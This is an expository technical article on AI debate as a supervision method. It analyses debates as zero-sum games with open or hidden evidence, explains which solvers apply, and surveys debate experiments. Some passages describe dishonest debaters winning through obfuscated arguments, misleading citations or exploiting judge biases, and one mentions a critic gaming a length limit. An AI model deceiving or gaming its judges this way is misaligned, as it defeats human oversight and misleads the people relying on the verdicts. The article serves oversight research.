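# AI Debate with Open or Hidden Evidence: Which Game-Solving Algorithms Apply and What They Cost

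## Debate as a game and what it means to solve it

AI debate is a way to supervise AI systems in which two of them argue for competing answers to a question and a judge, usually a person, decides which made the better case. It is meant for questions that the judge could not settle alone, such as whether a large piece of software works as described. The verdict is also used as a training signal, with the winner rewarded and the loser penalized by the same amount. This makes debate a zero-sum game, and game theorists have long known how to solve such games, which means computing the best way to play them. Which of their algorithms fits a given debate, and how much computation it needs, depends mostly on whether both debaters can see the same evidence.

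### The 2018 proposal

The idea comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. Their basic version runs as follows.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may coincide.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements and picks a winner.
5. The payoffs are zero-sum, so each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

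A debate protocol is the set of rules for who speaks when, who sees what, and how the verdict becomes a payoff. The transcript is the statements made so far. The judge follows a simple instruction, such as favouring whichever debater said the most useful true thing. Developers need the full debate only during training, and afterwards they can stop at step 2 and take the answer.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AIs debating where someone should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. They could also have argued about the beaches or the weather, so the transcript is only one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues propose that this one path can stand in for the whole tree. They compare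 it to Go, where a novice who could not assess a single move can still count the score at the end of a game between two masters and learn something about the opening position.

That inference requires strong players. If Bob has never heard of expedited passports, the judge sends the traveller to Alaska because Bob missed a good reply, so the verdict is no evidence against Bali. Irving and colleagues' hopes for debate therefore concern optimal play. Their central claim is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they treat as an empirical matter that may vary by setting. Where the claim holds, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither debater gains by changing its own alone) both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, can find approximate equilibria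 and stay near them. They ran a small experiment on images of digits and left further testing to later work.

Their main theorem also applies only when the debaters play optimally. In that case, a judge limited to polynomial-time computation can reach the right verdict on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Without an opposing debater, the judge can verify a single system's answers only for problems in the smaller class NP, where a correct answer comes with a short proof.

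So a guarantee about optimal play is worth something only if training gets near optimal play, and a more recent theorem gives some idea of how near. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, study a protocol in which one debater breaks a claim into subclaims and the other assigns probabilities to them. Under their assumptions about the problem, the first debater answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε in every approximate equilibrium, provided that the slack α, the most a debater could still gain by playing better, satisfies

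α < ε / ρ^(d+1).

Here d is the number of levels of subclaims, and ρ measures how strongly errors in the subclaims spread to the claim above them. The equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. If ρ = 4 (the paper's figure for a majority vote among studies of which two-thirds agree), d = 3 and ε = 0.01, the slack must stay below about 0.00004 on a payoff scale from −1 to 1. This is less strict than it looks, because the protocol's reward for a correct answer shrinks at the same rate, to 1/256, and training has to come within 1% of that reward. Still, the result does not cover a debater just because it argues well.

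### A two-turn debate as a game tree

A small invented debate introduces the vocabulary. Alice argues that a city should keep an old bridge open, and Bob argues that it should not. Alice has read an inspection report that is as likely to favour her answer as to contradict it. On her turn, she can cite the report as support, whether or not it supports her, or leave it out. If she cites it, Bob can challenge the claim or let it stand. If he challenges it, the judge reads the report and decides by it. If he lets it stand, the judge finds for Alice three times in four. If Alice leaves the report out, the judge has no evidence and tosses a coin.

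A win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. The numbers below are Alice's expected payoffs, and Bob's are the negatives of these.

```
What does the report say?
├─ it favours Alice (probability 1/2)
│   ├─ Alice cites it
│   │   ├─ Bob challenges ........... +1
│   │   └─ Bob lets it stand ........ +1/2
│   └─ Alice leaves it out .......... 0
└─ it contradicts Alice (probability 1/2)
    ├─ Alice cites it
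    │   ├─ Bob challenges ........... −1
    │   └─ Bob lets it stand ........ +1/2
    └─ Alice leaves it out .......... 0
```

All possible courses of the debate form a game tree, with a payoff at each leaf. The first branching is a chance move, which neither debater controls. Game theorists assign it to an extra player called chance, which *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (2019) defines as following a fixed random policy.

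Suppose Bob has read the report too. Each player now moves knowing everything that has happened so far, including the chance event, so the debate is a game of perfect information. Bob challenges a false citation but not a true one, since he would lose 1 by challenging a true citation and loses only 1/2 by accepting it. Alice can foresee both replies, so she cites the report when it favours her and leaves it out when it does not. Her payoff is 1/2 in the first case and 0 in the second, for an average of 1/4.

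If Bob can no longer see the report, then when Alice cites it, he could be at either of two positions in the tree, and he cannot tell which. Those two positions form an information set, a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart and must therefore treat alike, so Bob can no longer challenge only the false citations. Leyton-Brown and Wright note in their lecture slides, *Imperfect Information Extensive Form Games*, that perfect information is the special case in which every information set holds a single position, so one larger set anywhere in the tree gives a game of imperfect information.

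A pure strategy is a complete plan that fixes one move at every information set, including those that play may never reach. Alice has four pure strategies. Bob has four if he has read the report. If he has not, he has two, and no pair of pure strategies is stable. If Alice cites only favourable reports, Bob does best never to challenge. Alice then does better to cite every report. Once she does, Bob does better to challenge every time, and Alice does better to return to citing only favourable reports.

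The way out is a mixed strategy, one that chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Let Alice cite every favourable report and one unfavourable report in three, and let Bob challenge one citation in three. Against Alice's mixture, Bob concedes 1/3 on average if he always challenges:

½ · 1 + ½ · (⅓ · (−1) + ⅔ · 0) = ⅓

and he concedes the same if he never does:

½ · ½ + ½ · (⅓ · ½ + ⅔ · 0) = ⅓.

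Against Bob's mixture, Alice gets 2/3 by citing a favourable report and 0 with an unfavourable one, whether she cites it or not, so she cannot average more than 1/3. Neither player gains by changing strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. The value of the game is 1/3, the expected payoff that Alice can guarantee and that Bob can hold her to. Every equilibrium of a given two-player zero-sum game has the same value. Alice would average 1/4 if Bob had seen the report, so not seeing it loses him 1/12 on average.

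*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) defines a strategy's exploitability as what a fully rational opponent can expect to achieve against it above the value of the game. If Alice cites every report, Bob can hold her payoff to 0 by challenging every time, so her exploitability is 1/3. If she cites only favourable reports, Bob can hold her payoff to 1/4 by never challenging, so her exploitability is 1/12. Her equilibrium mixture has an exploitability of 0.

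The algorithms are also affected by whether players have perfect recall, meaning that they never forget what they have seen or done. Alice and Bob each move once, so they have nothing to forget, but in a longer debate a developer could remove perfect recall by showing a debater only the last part of the transcript. For a player with perfect recall, randomising separately at each move is equivalent to drawing a whole plan at random beforehand. Without perfect recall, the two methods can lead to different equilibria, as Leyton-Brown and Wright show with an example game.

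### Existence, honesty and computation

Discussions of AI debate often conflate three separate questions: whether an equilibrium exists, whether it is honest, and whether an algorithm can find it. A protocol can do well on one and badly on another. In the version of the bridge debate where Bob has not seen the report, an equilibrium exists and a few lines of arithmetic are enough to confirm it, but it is dishonest because Alice misrepresents one in three unfavourable reports.

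Nash proved that finite games written as a table of strategies have an equilibrium, and *Fast Convergence of Optimistic Gradient Ascent in Network Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games* (2022) notes that the result extends to game trees with perfect recall. A debate with a limit on the number and length of its statements is a finite game, so it has an equilibrium.

Whether equilibrium play is honest depends on the protocol and the judge. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, call a debate truth promoting when equilibrium play leads only to correct outcomes. In their simplest model, the debaters take turns revealing features of the world to a judge who updates correctly on each one. A debate of N rounds is truth promoting if the answer depends on at most N features, because either debater can then reveal everything relevant alone. With fewer rounds, this is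 not guaranteed even though both debaters see the entire world, so open evidence alone does not make play honest. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports from earlier work that systematic errors by the judge could also let a dishonest debater win. In such a debate, a better solver would produce the dishonest play more reliably.

Even when an honest equilibrium exists, debaters can lack the computing power to play it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example from earlier work on debate. Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two very large primes. She divides the possible factors into intervals and asserts that none of the intervals contains one. Both debaters can quickly test that the number is not prime, so Bob knows that one of her assertions is false. But to show which one, he would have to factor the number,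 and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. Bob has a winning reply at every step of the game tree, which a debater with unlimited computing power would play but a realistic one cannot. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and much of the recent theory consists of protocols designed to remove the advantage it gives. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, propose one in which honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it does best whatever the opponent does. They maintain that training finds such equilibria more easily in practice than Stackelberg equilibria.

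*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) separates the questions most carefully. It was written largely at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a given use. This one claims that training has reached an approximate equilibrium and, separately, that the system rarely errs in such equilibria, and each claim needs its own evidence. For the claim about training, the version that UK AISI posted online requires a proof that efficient equilibrium players exist, signs that training has settled, and reasons to think it has settled on an equilibrium of the whole game rather than a point where small changes no longer help. As evidence that training could find the equilibrium in reasonable time, the post cites algorithms that quickly solve a related kind of game when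 it is small enough to write out as a table. The post rightly calls this evidence weak, since a debate in ordinary language is far larger than that.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, make the same point about learning: the existence of a winning strategy does not imply that anyone can find it. In their setting, the debaters start without knowing how the judge decides and learn from one verdict at a time. They construct cases in which opposed debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Solving a game, in the sense used here, starts from an easier position because the tree and the payoffs at its leaves are known. The task is to compute optimal play from them, which can still take a lot of computation. The following sections examine that computation.

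If both debaters see all the evidence and every statement as it is made, a solver can work through the game tree from the leaves up, and neither debater needs to randomise. If one debater has evidence the other cannot see, optimal play generally requires randomising. The solver must then balance whole strategies against each other, using a linear program or regret minimisation, which takes much more memory.

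## How to tell which kind of game a protocol creates

The choice of solver depends mainly on what the debaters know. Many debate experiments use a hidden text, but usually only the judge cannot read it, so a hidden text does not by itself mean that the game has imperfect information. A short test distinguishes the two kinds of game.

### The test

1. List the players. A player is anyone who chooses moves to improve a payoff. A judge who applies a fixed rule is not a player, because a solver can build the rule into the payoffs.
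2. For each move, list what the mover has seen by then: the evidence, the earlier statements and the results of any chance events.
3. Check whether the mover lacks anything that another player knows. This includes a statement that the other player has already chosen but not yet shown.

If no player lacks this kind of information when choosing a move, a solver can treat the debate as a game of perfect information. In the bridge debate, step 3 identifies no missing information if both debaters have read the inspection report. If only Alice has read it, Bob doesn't know what it says when he decides whether to challenge her.

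### A passage that only the judge lacks

In both versions of the bridge debate, the judge sees the report only if Bob challenges a citation. The version in which both debaters have read the report is still a game of perfect information, because the judge's ignorance affects only the payoffs. If the judge had read it too, the rulings and the payoffs at the leaves would change, but backward induction would still work.

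In Kovařík and Carey's general model, both debaters see the whole state of the world, while the judge has only their arguments and the result of one experiment. They prefer to treat the judge as a set of parameters rather than as a player, so the argument phase has perfect information. A judge who asks questions can also be modelled this way if the judge's method of choosing them never changes, because the questions are then chance moves.

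The confusion probably comes from the term "information-asymmetric." *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses it for a debate in which both debaters read the source text and the judge sees only the transcript. That asymmetry is between the debaters and the judge, but the choice of solver depends on whether one debater knows something the other does not, and in this set-up neither does.

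### A judge who adapts to the debaters

A language model judge with frozen weights follows a fixed but complicated rule. A person who judges many debates may learn which tactics to distrust, and their rulings then depend on how the debaters usually play. If the judge also has a goal, such as being right, the game has a third player.

Suppose that both debaters have read the inspection report, and that the judge, who has not, wants to rule as the report would. The bridge debate now has at least two equilibria:

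- Alice cites only favourable reports, and Bob challenges only false citations. The judge finds for Alice if a citation goes unchallenged and for Bob if she leaves the report out. The judge is always right.
- Alice never cites the report, because the judge would take an unchallenged citation for a bluff and find for Bob, who would therefore let it stand. Her silence reveals nothing, so the judge tosses a coin and is right half the time.

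In both cases, no player gains by changing strategy alone. Alice averages 0 either way, but the judge does twice as well in one equilibrium as in the other. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where every equilibrium has the same value, so it hardly matters which one a solver finds. The choice of equilibrium matters a great deal when the judge is adaptive, so the two-player methods no longer apply directly. The judge also rules without knowing the report, which makes this a game of imperfect information even though the debaters hide nothing from each other.

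A developer can remove the third player by having the judge commit to a rule in advance, which leaves a two-player game between the debaters. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies a judge who announces each debater's probability of winning for every pair of arguments. The hard part is then choosing the rule. Calculating how often a given rule errs takes polynomial time, but deciding whether some rule always rewards the right debater is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

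### Evidence that one debater lacks

Heckett and Conitzer also show what changes when the debaters cannot see each other's evidence. In their main example, a politician wants to know whether minimum-wage rises have tended to help or harm productivity, and asks two economists with opposing views to submit four historical cases each. Of 40 rises on record, 32 support one economist and 8 support the other. The politician does not know which economist has the 32 and has time to check only the submitted cases.

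If both economists know all 40 cases, each knows what the other could submit, and the debate splits into a separate zero-sum game for every possible state of the evidence. If each knows only the cases on their own side, neither can tell which of those games they are playing, so each must choose a submission that does well on average against whatever cases the other might have. This is a Bayesian game, in which chance gives the players private information, and it requires the solvers for imperfect information.

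What the economists know about each other also affects how well the politician can judge between them. The economist with 32 cases can choose among 35,960 sets of four, and the economist with 8 among only 70. Suppose the politician publishes a random ranking of all possible sets and favours whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with fewer cases then wins about once in 515 debates. This rule works even if the economists know nothing about each other's cases, but Heckett and Conitzer prove that in that setting, doubling the ratio of options may in general at best halve the error. If the economists do know each other's cases, some rules have an error that falls faster than the reciprocal of any polynomial in that ratio.

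Private evidence can also arise without anyone planning it. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) count retrieved documents as part of a model's private state, along with its weights. Two debaters that search separately can therefore end up with different evidence. The debater prompt in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asks for web sources and tells each debater to prioritise those that strongly support its stance. If both debaters work from the same set of sources, the evidence is open. If each runs its own search, a debater can leave out an unfavourable document that its opponent never found.

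### Simultaneous statements

When the debaters write at the same time, neither knows what the other has just chosen. This makes the debate a game of imperfect information even if all the evidence is shared, and optimal play may require randomising. Both statements become public at the end of the round, so a solver can treat each round as a small table of payoffs. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the debaters choose their opening answers this way, and each can work out the value of the argument that would follow any pair of answers.

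Designers often choose simultaneous rounds to avoid favouring one speaker. In Kovařík and Carey's simplest model, a debater never does worse by speaking second. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* uses simultaneous rounds because earlier work found that judges can favour the second speaker. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran debates with both simultaneous and sequential turns and found no significant difference in judge accuracy. Their debaters were prompted models with no debate training, so they may have missed advantages that an optimal player would use.

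### Uncertainty that the debaters share

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ask a frozen judge model to vote eight times and reward each debater with its share of the votes. If six votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The debaters can't predict the votes exactly, but neither knows more about them than the other. The votes are a chance move after the last statement, and a solver can replace them with their average. The payoff of +1/2 for an unchallenged citation in the bridge debate is already an average of this kind.

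A judge's existing beliefs are a less obvious example. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* recorded the judges' beliefs before the debate but did not tell the debaters what they were. Strictly speaking, those beliefs are a past chance event unknown to the debaters, so the tree contains information sets with more than one position. But if nothing reveals the beliefs before the verdict, the solver can move the chance event to the end of the tree without changing either debater's options. If the judge revealed the beliefs to both debaters halfway through, the chance event would belong at that point. Revealing them to only one debater would create hidden information.

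### Limited computing power and private scratchpads

Irving and colleagues note in a footnote that a model with limited capacity can make a game of perfect information act like one of imperfect information. For example, Alice may falsely claim that a large number is prime. Bob can see the number, but a realistic Bob cannot work out which of her intervals contains a factor, so he has to respond the same way wherever the factor is. Positions that are separate in the game tree therefore form a single information set for him.

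If a factor lies in one of 1,000 intervals and Bob can dispute only one of them, his best plan is to pick at random, and he is right in one of every 1,000 debates on average. Zhang and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to a conference schedule with J requirements, where a person who checks one requirement at random exposes a faulty schedule with probability at least 1/J.

If Alice knows where the factor is, for example because she multiplied the two primes herself, her knowledge works like private evidence. But she may not know where it is. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe experiments at OpenAI in 2019 in which some arguments were too big for either debater to understand. The rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not point to a flaw, so a dishonest debater could win with a long argument that was slightly wrong somewhere. Neither debater knew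 where the flaw was, but only the honest one had to find it.

None of this changes the game tree. Backward induction on the full tree still gives the right value if there is enough compute to run it, but the models may play very differently from the solution. A researcher could group the positions that a given model confuses into information sets, but these sets would differ between models and change during training.

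In both studies led by Kenton, each debater reasons in a private scratchpad that its opponent cannot read. For players with unlimited computing power, this does not change the value of a turn-based debate with open evidence. Backward induction gives Alice a strategy that depends only on the evidence and the transcript, and it guarantees her the value of the game whatever Bob plans in private. Bob has a matching strategy against her. For limited players, the scratchpad can matter, because reading Alice's notes might give Bob the result of a calculation that he could not do himself. If a debater uses the scratchpad to search for documents, whatever it finds is evidence, so step 3 of the test applies.

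### The reading-comprehension debates

The best-known experiments with hidden texts use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had writers argue for a right or a wrong answer and support it with excerpts. The judges saw both arguments and had 90 seconds to look at the passage. The excerpts made the judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

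*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments and gave the judges five minutes. When the judges had little incentive to abstain, they answered correctly 74.8% of the time with excerpts alone and 72.2% when they also saw arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was not significant. In both studies, the writers could read the whole passage but not what their opponent was writing in the same turn, so the evidence was open and the statements were simultaneous. The payoffs in the two-turn study were not zero-sum, because writers earned a larger bonus for persuading a judge of a wrong answer than of a right one.

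In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge saw only short quotes from the story, and the debaters were people, mostly university students with competitive debating experience. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% under consultancy, a baseline in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. With GPT-4 as the debater, accuracy did not differ between debate and consultancy. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier null results to longer debates, a judge who could not read the story at all, and the judge's freedom to ask questions. None of these factors concerns what the debaters know about each other's evidence.

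Both of Michael and colleagues' debaters had read the story, but the protocol is still not a two-player zero-sum game. The judge decided when to stop and was scored for accuracy, with a small penalty for each extra round. After each debate the judge learned the right answer, which the researchers intended to improve the judge's strategy. By the test above, the judge is therefore a third player. The debaters' combined score also varies, falling as the judge becomes more confident. Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's answer, so the two scores add up to −2 if the judge ends at 50:50 and to about −3.5 at 90:10.

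In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate for three rounds, making their statements simultaneously in each round, with a tool that verified quotes. Model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for judges who saw only the question and the two answers. With a model as judge, this is a two-player game with open evidence and simultaneous statements. In one variant the judge can comment after each round, but a frozen model's comments are chance moves, so the classification does not change.

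The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues is the clearest evidence that hiding a passage from the judge is different from hiding information between debaters. In three of its nine tasks, the debaters have an article that the judge cannot see, and in the rest everyone has the same material. When the article was hidden, all but the weakest judge did better after a debate than when answering alone, though not as well as judges who could read the article. When nothing was hidden, debate gave a small advantage or none. Hiding the article made a large difference to how much debate helped the judges, but the debaters played the same kind of game in all nine tasks because they always had the same material as each other.

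### Experiments since 2025

Several recent experiments don't use a hidden passage. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), two models argue over which suspect in a story is guilty. They take turns and share a pool of evidence that they can't add to, so with a fixed judge the game has perfect information. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge also sees the problem and the proposed answer, and the difficulty is in checking the answer.

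In a 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues used debate to train a model on mathematics problems. Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it, and in one version Alice replies. Their roles differ, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend for practical debates, but both see the problem and every statement. With a frozen judge and alternating turns, this is again a game of perfect information, apart from the private scratchpads. The payoffs have a constant sum unless a debater is penalised for bad formatting or exceeding a word limit. The researchers added the word limit after preliminary runs in which Bob won nearly every debate by writing longer critiques. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at about 75%, compared with 73% for a model trained on the judge's verdicts without a critic. The larger benefit of the critic was that it prevented the collapse in accuracy that otherwise occurred later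 in training.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. The debaters had no privileged text and wrote simultaneously. Each participant judged only one debate and had no chance to learn the debaters' habits, so it is reasonable to treat these judges as following a fixed, noisy rule.

None of these debates gives the two sides different evidence. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) deliberately gives its agents different evidence, so their information sets contain more than one position, but a zero-sum solver would not apply because the agents cooperate on a forecast. The paper finds that discussion brings little measurable benefit when all the agents have the same evidence, and warns that poor private evidence could leave them confidently divided. The benefit of discussing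 different evidence may not carry over to debate, where each side has a reason to withhold whatever helps the other.

The table below matches each case to a solver. A protocol can combine several cases. If the judge is adaptive, that has to be handled first. Private evidence then rules out plain backward induction.

| Case | Kind of game | Solver | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters share all evidence and take turns; a fixed judge may lack it | Perfect information | Backward induction (minimax) | Kenton and colleagues, 2026 |
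| The judge adapts to the debaters | Three players, imperfect information | No two-player solver directly; commit the judge to a rule, then classify again | Michael and colleagues |
| One debater has private evidence, or both do | Imperfect information | Linear program or regret minimisation | The bridge debate when Bob has not read the report |
| Statements are simultaneous and evidence is shared | Imperfect information within each round | A payoff table for each round, working backwards | Khan and colleagues, with a model judge |
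| Debaters share the same uncertainty | Same as without the uncertainty | Same solver, with average payoffs | Eight votes from a noisy judge |
| Debaters have limited computing power | Same tree, but play may resemble imperfect information | Same solver, but its solution may not predict the debaters' play | The debate about a large number |

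## Solving a debate in which both debaters see everything

When the debaters share all the evidence and take turns, a solver can start with the last speaker, who will get no reply and so only has to pick the statement that leads to the best verdict. Once the solver has computed the last speaker's choice after every possible transcript, it can find the previous speaker's choice just as easily, and so on back to the opening statement. Game theorists call this method backward induction. In a zero-sum game they also call it minimax, because Alice maximizes her payoff and Bob minimizes it.

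### Working backwards from the verdict

1. Use the judge's rule to write Alice's payoff at every leaf of the game tree.
2. Find a position where every possible next position already has a value. If Alice moves there, give it the highest of those values. If Bob moves there, give it the lowest. If it is a chance move, give it the average, weighted by the probabilities.
3. Repeat step 2 until the starting position has a value. This is the value of the game, and the moves picked along the way form an optimal strategy for each debater.

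If V(s) is the value of position s, and sa is the position that follows when someone makes move a at s, the recursion is:

```
V(s) = Alice's payoff           if the debate is over at s
V(s) = max over a of V(sa)      if Alice moves at s
V(s) = min over a of V(sa)      if Bob moves at s
V(s) = sum over a of p(a)·V(sa) if chance moves at s
```

For the bridge debate where both debaters have read the inspection report, the recursion gives the same ¼ as before:

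½ · max(min(1, ½), 0) + ½ · max(min(−1, ½), 0) = ½ · ½ + ½ · 0 = ¼.

Neither debater needs to randomise. If Alice chooses randomly among several statements, her expected value is a weighted average of their values, which can't exceed the value of the best one. Randomising helps in games where the opponent must act without knowing the player's move, but Bob hears Alice's statement before he replies.

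A solver can also work out the best move at each position using only the part of the tree below it, because the player to move knows which position the debate has reached. Other branches affect only how likely the debate is to get there. For example, Bob should challenge a false citation whether unfavourable reports are common or rare. If he had not read the report, his best reply would depend on how often Alice cites unfavourable reports, so the solver would have to consider other branches too.

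*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) shows that the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium by showing that each is a best response to the other. They are also optimal at positions that neither player should reach, a stronger property called subgame perfection. This is useful in practice because real debaters make mistakes, and their opponents then need a good reply. Solving a debate with a fixed judge requires only one such equilibrium. According to *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), finding one takes time proportional to the size of the tree, while finding all the equilibria can take time proportional to the cube of that size.

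Memory is less of a problem than time. A solver can work depth first, which means it follows one line of play to a verdict, steps back one statement, tries the next alternative, and discards each branch once it has a value. It only has to store the current line and the best value found so far at each position on it. For a debate of eight statements, that is about eight positions, however many statements the debaters can choose from. The PSPACE theorem of Irving and colleagues relies on the same way of saving memory. But the solver still has to visit every leaf, and a debate with ten possible statements per turn has 100 million leaves. Storing a complete strategy would take much more memory, though a debater can avoid this by running the solver again before each statement.

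### Skipping branches with alpha-beta pruning

Much of that work is unnecessary. Suppose Alice makes one of three claims, Bob raises one of three objections, and the judge decides. The table below shows Alice's chance of winning for each claim and objection, and the solver reads it row by row.

| | Objection 1 | Objection 2 | Objection 3 | Value of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
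| Claim 2 | 0.4 | not read | not read | at most 0.4 |
| Claim 3 | 0.5 | not read | not read | at most 0.5 |

Bob would answer claim 1 with the objection that leaves Alice a 0.6 chance, so she can get at least 0.6. The first objection to claim 2 leaves her only 0.4. If Bob has a better one, the claim is even worse for her, so the solver skips the remaining objections. It drops claim 3 after one objection for the same reason. The value of the game is 0.6, and the solver has read five of the nine leaves.

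In a longer debate, the solver carries two numbers down the tree. Alpha is the best result Alice can already guarantee elsewhere, and beta is the best Bob can. If a position is worse for either player than their guaranteed result, that player will avoid it, so the solver can stop examining it.

```
solve(position, alpha, beta):
    if the debate is over:
        return Alice's chance of winning
    if Alice moves:
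        best = 0
        for each possible statement:
            value = solve(next position, max(alpha, best), beta)
            best = max(best, value)
            if best >= beta: stop trying statements
        return best
    if Bob moves:
        best = 1
        for each possible statement:
            value = solve(next position, alpha, min(beta, best))
            best = min(best, value)
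            if best <= alpha: stop trying statements
        return best

start with solve(opening position, 0, 1)
```

At a chance move, the simplest extension solves every outcome with alpha and beta reset to 0 and 1, then returns the average.

Pruning does not change the value of the game, but it leaves the strategy incomplete. If Alice makes claim 2 by mistake, Bob can use the objection the solver found, which limits her to 0.4, but one that the solver skipped might limit her to 0.2. Bob should therefore run the solver again from that position.

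The standard analysis of how much pruning can save is by Knuth and Moore (1975), in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*. With b possible statements at each turn and d turns, the smallest number of leaves that alpha-beta can read is

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and ⌊ ⌋ rounding down. The ChessProgramming page *Alpha Beta* credits the formula to Levin in 1961.

The table shows where the formula comes from. To confirm that Alice can get at least 0.6, the solver must read all of Bob's objections to one claim, which is three leaves. To confirm that she can't get more, it must read one good objection to each claim, which is also three leaves. One leaf is in both groups, so the total is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. For the debate with ten statements per turn and eight turns, the minimum is 19,999 leaves instead of 100 million. Perfect pruning therefore lets a solver look about twice as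 far ahead for the same number of leaves.

How close a solver gets to the minimum depends on the order in which it tries the statements. Suppose the four unread entries in the table are all 0.9. If the solver examines claim 2 first, then claim 3, then claim 1, each claim is better than the last, so it has to read all nine leaves. It also reads all nine if it starts with claim 1 but leaves Bob's best objections to claims 2 and 3 until last. The best statement is unknown before the search, so the solver has to guess which to try first. The Netlib page *Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* describes the ordering in real chess programs as almost perfect. Debate has no comparable record of experience, although a language model's guess at the strongest objection would be an obvious place to start.

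*Minibal* (2026) lists two other common refinements. With iterative deepening, the solver searches a few moves ahead first and uses the results to order a deeper search. In a debate, this requires a judge who can score an unfinished transcript. A transposition table stores the positions the solver has already evaluated, so it can reuse the results if another sequence of moves leads to the same position. This takes more memory and helps only if the order of the statements does not affect the judge.

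### When both debaters speak at once

Backward induction also works when the debaters make their statements simultaneously. Each pair of statements leads to a separate game with its own value, and those values fill the payoff table for the round. At each position, the solver must find the equilibrium of a small table, whereas in a turn-based game it only needs to take a maximum or a minimum. *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) calls games of this kind "stacked matrix games".

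Suppose that in the last round Alice argues from either cost or safety, while Bob prepares a rebuttal to one of the two. Her chances of winning are:

| | Bob rebuts cost | Bob rebuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| Alice argues from cost | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Alice argues from safety | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Whichever argument Alice settles on, Bob would like to rebut it. In equilibrium, she argues from cost one time in four:

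¼ · 0.2 + ¾ · 0.6 = ¼ · 0.8 + ¾ · 0.4 = 0.5.

Bob rebuts each argument half the time, so his opponent can average no more than 0.5 whatever she does. The solver records 0.5 as the value of this round and enters it in one cell of the table for the previous round.

If Alice had to speak first, she would argue from safety and get 0.4. If Bob had to speak first, he would rebut cost and Alice would get 0.6. The simultaneous value always lies between the values for the two speaking orders, or equals one of them. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) notes that finding a joint solution at every decision point takes more computation than solving a turn-based game.

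Ordinary alpha-beta pruning is also no longer safe. One strong objection is enough to rule out a claim in a turn-based debate. But in a simultaneous round, Bob chooses his objection without knowing Alice's claim, so a claim with one bad entry can still belong in her mixture. In the table above, arguing from cost has the worst entry, and Alice still does it a quarter of the time.

### The digit-image debate

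The experiment in the 2018 paper was a turn-based game with open evidence. Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image, but the judge did not. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing one pixel of the digit, never of the background, until the judge had seen four or six pixels. They could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about what a pixel showed.

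The judge was a small neural network that the researchers had already trained to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels. They kept it fixed during the debates because training it together with the debaters would have required knowing the right answers, and debate is supposed to work without them. The judge picked whichever of the two claimed digits it scored higher.

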